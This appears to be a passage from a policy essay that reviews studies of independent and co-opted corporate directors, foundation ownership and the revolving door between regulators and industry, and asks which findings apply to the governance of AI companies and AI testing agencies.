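A change in the law allowed a better test of how outside directors affect company performance. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required listed companies to have fully independent audit committees. The stock exchanges then required most boards to have an independent majority. Some companies already complied, while others had to add outsiders. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used this difference to estimate the effect of outside directors. It found that they improved performance where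 they could easily learn about the company and worsened it where learning about the company was difficult.

In a 2007 draft, Duchin and colleagues reported that about 36% of 2,897 firms did not yet comply in 2000. By 2005 those firms had raised the outsiders' share of board seats by about 11 percentage points more than the others had. The researchers used stock analysts' forecasts to judge how hard it was for outside directors to get information about a company. If many analysts follow a company, and their earnings forecasts agree and prove accurate, an outside director can presumably understand its business fairly easily.

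| Estimated effect of ten percentage points more outside directors, 2000–2005 | Information is cheap | Information is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 2.9 points higher | 3.9 points lower |
| Tobin's Q (roughly, market value divided by the book value of assets) | 19% higher | 31% lower |

The draft shows no clear average effect across all firms, because the gains and losses roughly cancel out. That may be why Bhagat and Black found no effect.

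The direction of these results is more believable than their size. By these estimates, replacing one insider with an outsider on a board of ten would change the return on assets by three or four percentage points, when the average return was about 15%. Without using the legal change to separate cause from effect, the estimated gain in return on assets at easily understood firms was only about a sixth as large. The method also assumes that the reforms affected the two groups differently only through their boards, but firms that had to change their boards may also have had to change their accounting.

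*Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) compares companies that had to appoint new directors to meet the new rules with companies that only reclassified existing directors as independent, which the legal definition allowed. The companies that appointed new directors did worse, which suggests that at least some of the old boards had served shareholders reasonably well.

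Companies could also follow board independence rules without appointing tougher directors. *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (Wintoki and Xi, 2019) found that firms responded to Sarbanes-Oxley by replacing inside directors with outsiders who had social ties to the chief executive or other managers.

Boards can also have too few insiders. Faleye (2014) studied American firms where the chief executive is the only employee on the board. Their return on assets was 0.78 percentage points lower than other firms', and their Tobin's Q was 4.2% lower. One explanation is that these directors rarely hear from any other manager, so they learn about the business mostly from the person they supervise. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all have such boards. Companies choose this arrangement, so it may not have caused the differences, but inviting the head of safety to every board meeting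 would be an easy precaution.

### What happens when a director dies

*The value of independent directors* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2010) examined share prices after directors of American companies died suddenly between 1994 and 2007. A fall in the share price after a sudden death is better evidence of a director's value than a fall after a resignation, because a director who resigns may have seen trouble coming. Of the 229 directors who died, 108 were independent, according to a research summary from the university HKUST (2011). Shares in the independent directors' companies fell by 0.85% on average, or about $35 million for a typical company in the sample.

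An earlier draft by Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen (2008), *The Value of Independent Directors*, reported no significant fall in share prices after the deaths of insiders or of outsiders with ties to the company, which suggests that investors were not just reacting to a death. Independent directors might also be abler, so the researchers looked at 30 people who were independent on some boards and not on others. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Firm Board Outsiders* reports that this comparison put the value of independence at about 5% of the share price. That is nearly six times the average fall after an independent director's death, and it rests on only 30 people, so the smaller figure is safer to use.

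Even the smaller figure may not apply to most independent directors. Fogel, Ma and Morck found in *Powerful Independent Directors* that shares fell significantly after a director's death only when the director was well connected in business networks. They think connections give directors better information and more credibility when they challenge a chief executive. If they are right, an academic who is new to corporate boards might pass every test of independence and still have little effect.

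Share prices measure what investors expect a director to be worth, and investors see almost nothing of what happens in a boardroom. Part of the fall in share price after a company loses a director may also reflect the cost and uncertainty of finding a replacement.

### Directors who arrived under the chief executive

Nguyen and Nielsen also found that shares fell further when the current chief executive had not appointed the director who died. Coles, Daniel and Naveen studied this difference directly in *Co-opted Boards* (2014), using data on S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010. They call directors who joined after the chief executive took office "co-opted", because the chief executive probably had a say in choosing them. On average, 47% of directors were co-opted.

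Coles and colleagues measured how much more likely a board was to dismiss its chief executive after poor results. If the annual chance of dismissal were 2% after a good year and 8% after a bad one, a rise in co-option of one standard deviation, a typical difference between boards, would shrink that six-point gap by about two-thirds, to two points. Chief executives with more co-opted boards were also paid more, but their pay was not more closely tied to performance. The conventional measure of board independence explained little of this.

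The 2002 reforms helped to separate cause from effect here too. Companies that lacked an independent majority had to add directors under the sitting chief executive, which made their boards both more independent and more co-opted. The results were broadly the same. The main weakness is that the researchers counted every departure before the age of 60 as a dismissal, because companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive. Some of those people must have left for better jobs.

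CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025) links co-opted directors to stronger takeover defences, which make it harder for shareholders to replace a poor manager. But *The bright side of co‐opted boards* presents evidence that such boards promote innovation, because managers who do not fear for their jobs can risk a failed project. At an AI company, the same job security could encourage managers to pursue a long safety project or a reckless launch.

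By this measure, seven of the nine directors of OpenAI's for-profit company (78%) are co-opted, because all but Altman and D'Angelo joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019. That share is well above the study's average. Anthropic's would be higher still, since Dario Amodei has run the company from the start. But the measure uses a director's date of arrival as a stand-in for the chief executive's influence. The Trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, so applying the finding there would require knowing how much managers influence the trustees' choices.

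### Start-up boards

The studies of listed companies don't cover the earlier years, when founders and investors settle who controls the business. *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) tracks directors as they join and leave the boards of American start-ups backed by venture capital. Founders usually control the board at first. Typically, an independent director joins after the second round of funding and holds the deciding vote between founders and investors. Later the investors take control, and the independent directors mainly give advice.

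Ewens and Malenko found that start-ups were especially likely to have such a director when founders and investors had more to disagree about. This fits the idea that the director is there to mediate, but it does not show how well mediation works, because founders and investors who can agree on a mediator might have settled their disputes without one.

The leading AI companies developed differently. In 2023, OpenAI's board had no member whom both founders and investors had chosen. At Anthropic in October 2026, the chief executive broke ties, rather than an independent director.

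### Share ownership and foundation ownership

Agency theory predicts that directors with money at stake will supervise managers more closely. In 1999, Sanjai Bhagat, Dennis Carey and Charles Elson found some support for this in data on large American companies. Where outside directors owned more stock by dollar value, companies tended to perform better, and boards were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results.

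That correlation doesn't show that owning shares makes directors more effective, because people like to own shares in companies they expect to do well. A director who buys $500,000 of stock because she has seen a promising product will appear in the data as a shareholder at a successful company, even if she never asks a useful question. The evidence on ownership is weaker than the evidence on independence because no law has required directors to buy shares at some companies but not at comparable ones.

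Research on foundation ownership studies the opposite arrangement, in which the people in control gain little personally. In 2018, Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and colleagues compared foundation-owned Danish companies with other companies. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. These qualities are useful to a company that must resist pressure for quick profits. But replacing managers less often can reflect either patience or weak supervision, and Coles and colleagues would suspect weak supervision. Founders may also have been more willing to leave a company to a foundation if it was already sound.

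The chocolate maker Hershey provides a sharper test of what a charity's control costs other shareholders. In July 2002, news broke that the trust controlling the company planned to sell its stake. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff calculated that Hershey's shares rose by more than 25% relative to the market, then fell by nearly 12% when the trust abandoned the sale. Buyers normally pay extra for control of any company, so the rise reflects more than the trust's shortcomings. The share price also did not include the possible harm to the local community that had led Pennsylvania's attorney general to oppose the sale.

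### Whether lobbyists sell contacts or knowledge

A company may hire a former official for their knowledge or contacts, or to reward past favours. These reasons are hard to separate because all three usually apply to the same person.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) separates the value of lobbyists' contacts from the value of their knowledge. It tracks lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, they lost a powerful contact but still knew as much about Congress. Their revenue fell immediately by 24% and did not recover. The fall was larger when the senator had sat on powerful committees.

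Lobbyists' revenue dropped sharply even when the senators they were connected to left unexpectedly, according to researchers quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). This suggests that the lobbyists didn't simply lose clients for the same reason the senators left, such as a shift in public opinion.

Clients may have paid some of the other 76% of the revenue for the lobbyists' other contacts in Congress rather than for their skill. The study also measures only what clients were willing to pay for. A senator may have taken the lobbyist's calls without changing his vote.

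AI companies kept hiring former Biden officials after January 2025, when many of those officials' closest political contacts had also left government. The companies therefore probably wanted more than access to the people in power. They may have wanted the officials' knowledge, their contacts among career civil servants, or friends in a future Democratic administration.

### Patent examiners

At the US Patent and Trademark Office, examiners decide alone or in small groups whether an invention deserves a patent. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners who left for private jobs had granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms.

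There is an innocent explanation. An examiner who knows a firm's technology well may recognise its good ideas more easily, and the firm may hire her for the same knowledge. Tabakovic and Wollmann give three reasons to doubt that this is the whole story:

- Examiners were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, including firms near the eventual employer. Familiarity with one firm would not explain kindness to its neighbours, but a wish to work in that city would.
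- The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners, and weaker in recessions, when being kind to a firm was less likely to lead to a job.
- Later patents cited the affected patents less often, which suggests that the inventions were less important. An examiner who was only better at spotting good ideas would have approved better patents.

A patent examiner can be generous to every firm she might like to work for without discussing a job with any of them, so rules that begin when job talks start can't easily prevent this bias. The main limitations of this evidence are that citations are a rough measure of a patent's quality and that patent work differs from most regulation, because an examiner handles many similar applications and outsiders seldom notice a mistaken approval.

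### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, reached a nearly opposite result. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. If lawyers went easy on defendants to please law firms, those who later joined private firms should have won weaker results. If they wanted to advertise their skill, they should have won stronger ones. Overall, the evidence favoured skill, with some signs of leniency in parts of the sample.

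The study covers only cases that the SEC took to court. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project On Government Oversight, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached court. The most valuable favour an SEC lawyer could do for a future client would be to drop an investigation early, which would leave no case for the study to count. *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”* (Hayes, 2015) also examines how well the study's three measures of results reflect the quality of enforcement.

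The contrast with the patent office may arise because law firms can watch trial lawyers in court and may want to hire those who have beaten strong opponents. A company that hires a patent examiner, however, gains nothing from her past rejections of its applications.

### Bank supervisors

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used the careers of American bank supervisors to test two explanations for their moves into banking. One is that banks hire supervisors to repay leniency, in which case departures should be common when enforcement is lax. The other, which the paper calls "regulatory schooling", is that banks hire them because they understand complicated rules. Departures should then rise when regulators are strict, because that knowledge is worth more.

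"The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation" compared states and periods with more and fewer enforcement actions against banks. More supervisors left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. This fits the "regulatory schooling" hypothesis, that banks hire supervisors for their knowledge of the rules, better than the hypothesis that supervisors go easy on banks in return for jobs. Even more people joined the regulators during those periods, so the agencies did not shrink.

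This evidence is less direct than a record of individual decisions. Strict enforcement also gives banks a stronger reason to hire someone who can persuade former colleagues to ease off, and a few corrupt supervisors could go unnoticed in the figures among many honest ones.

The study also found that regulators had increasing trouble keeping staff, especially more educated staff. Liberty Street Economics (2015), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported that people moved into regulation when the economy was weak. An AI testing agency would probably find it harder to recruit during an AI boom.

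### What companies gain from hiring regulators

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied what happens when financial firms hire former regulators. Of the 994 listed firms in their sample, 31% had at least one director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. When a firm announced that it was hiring a former regulator, its shares rose an average of 0.6% more than its industry's. Shive and Forster found no such rise when these firms made other changes among their top three executives.

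A higher share price could reflect either favours or skill, so Shive and Forster also checked what the firms did next. In the quarter after the hire, the firms became less risky and did more to manage their risks. The effect was strongest when the new executive came from an agency that directly supervised financial risk, and it was absent at firms that no regulator supervised. A firm that expected its new executive to obtain lenient treatment would have had more reason to take risks.

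But a firm that has already decided to become more cautious may hire a former supervisor to help, in which case the hire would be a sign of the change rather than its cause. Such a hire at an AI company would still be useful to know about, as long as the company's risks actually fall.

### Newer studies, and the cost of restrictions

Recent research has not settled the argument. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that the effects of the revolving door depend on which agency an official leaves and what role she takes next. The differing findings for the patent office and the SEC fit that conclusion.

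People also move from industry into government, as Christiano did. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes research by Sara Toynbee and colleagues on SEC staff who review companies' filings. Reviewers hired from industry favoured their former employers at first, but this faded over time. Indirect ties could also weaken their oversight. These findings support temporary recusal from work on a former employer, but a rule limited to that employer would not cover indirect ties.

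The drawbacks of restricting officials' later jobs have been easier to measure. Some federal restrictions apply only to employees whose base salary is above a threshold. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used payroll records for 22 million federal employees and found an unusually large number earning just below the threshold. These employees appear to have given up pay to avoid the restrictions. The pattern was concentrated in agencies with broad powers over industry.

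Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* estimates that tighter revolving-door limits would shrink the supply of people willing to work for the government by only 0.14%. It also estimates that removing all limits would increase that supply by 0.07% and make regulators almost 3% more lenient, saving companies about $340 million a year in compliance costs.

These figures suggest that the worry about driving away talented people, which ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) also raises, may be exaggerated for most public servants. But they are a poor guide to AI testers, because the limits in the study mainly restrict contact with an official's old agency, and few federal employees could earn five times their salary by changing jobs. A 0.14% loss could also do serious damage if the people lost were the few who can evaluate a frontier model.

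Research on elected politicians gives another reason for caution. In a 2025 summary of their research for the Cato Institute, Raymond Fisman and colleagues reported that state laws restricting lobbying by former legislators changed who entered politics and who left. Politicians who became lobbyists had, on average, more advanced degrees and had attended higher-ranked colleges, so a restriction is most likely to affect educated people with good alternatives.

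### Which findings carry over to AI companies

The board studies mostly measure success by profits or share prices. In the invented case of the $190 billion company, the release was worth $8 billion to shareholders but did more harm than good overall. If investors expected one director to block it and she suddenly died, the shares should rise by about 4%. She would then count as a bad director under Nguyen and Nielsen's method.

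The results on share ownership are the hardest to apply to AI companies, because they concern only how well directors serve shareholders, whose interests can diverge from the public's. In banking, Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz found that large banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the financial crisis of 2007–08. These boards may have approved risks that looked good for shareholders at the time, and governments and borrowers then bore part of the losses. This was a single crisis, and the banks' boards differed in many other ways, but it is closer to the danger at an AI company than the normal business conditions in which most firms operate.

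Findings about whether a board can do its job depend less on whose interests it serves. A board that will not dismiss a chief executive for poor profits is unlikely to dismiss one for hiding a safety problem, so the evidence on co-opted directors deserves weight. So does the finding that outside directors need information they can get easily. But Duchin and colleagues measured how easily outsiders could predict earnings, and a director can understand an AI company's revenue without knowing whether its model could help someone build a weapon. Adding a bank's chief executive to the board may improve its understanding of the company's finances but not of the dangers of its models.

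Board independence has less empirical support than its place in the rules suggests. In *The Political Economy of Board Independence*, Velikonja considers the evidence inconclusive on whether independent boards improve performance or reduce misconduct. She argues that large investors favour independence because it displaces more meaningful reform. The same would happen with AI companies if a government accepted independent boards in place of outside safety tests.

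The revolving-door studies apply better to AI, because patents and fraud cases affect the public as well as the companies involved. A government evaluator's work on an AI model resembles a patent examiner's, since a small team judges, mostly in private, a company that might hire its members. Publishing more of the evaluations, with the testers' names, could make the job more like a trial lawyer's by letting testers build a reputation for finding problems that others had missed. This is only an inference from two studies of very different agencies, and it would not hold if AI companies preferred to hire the testers who had found the fewest problems.
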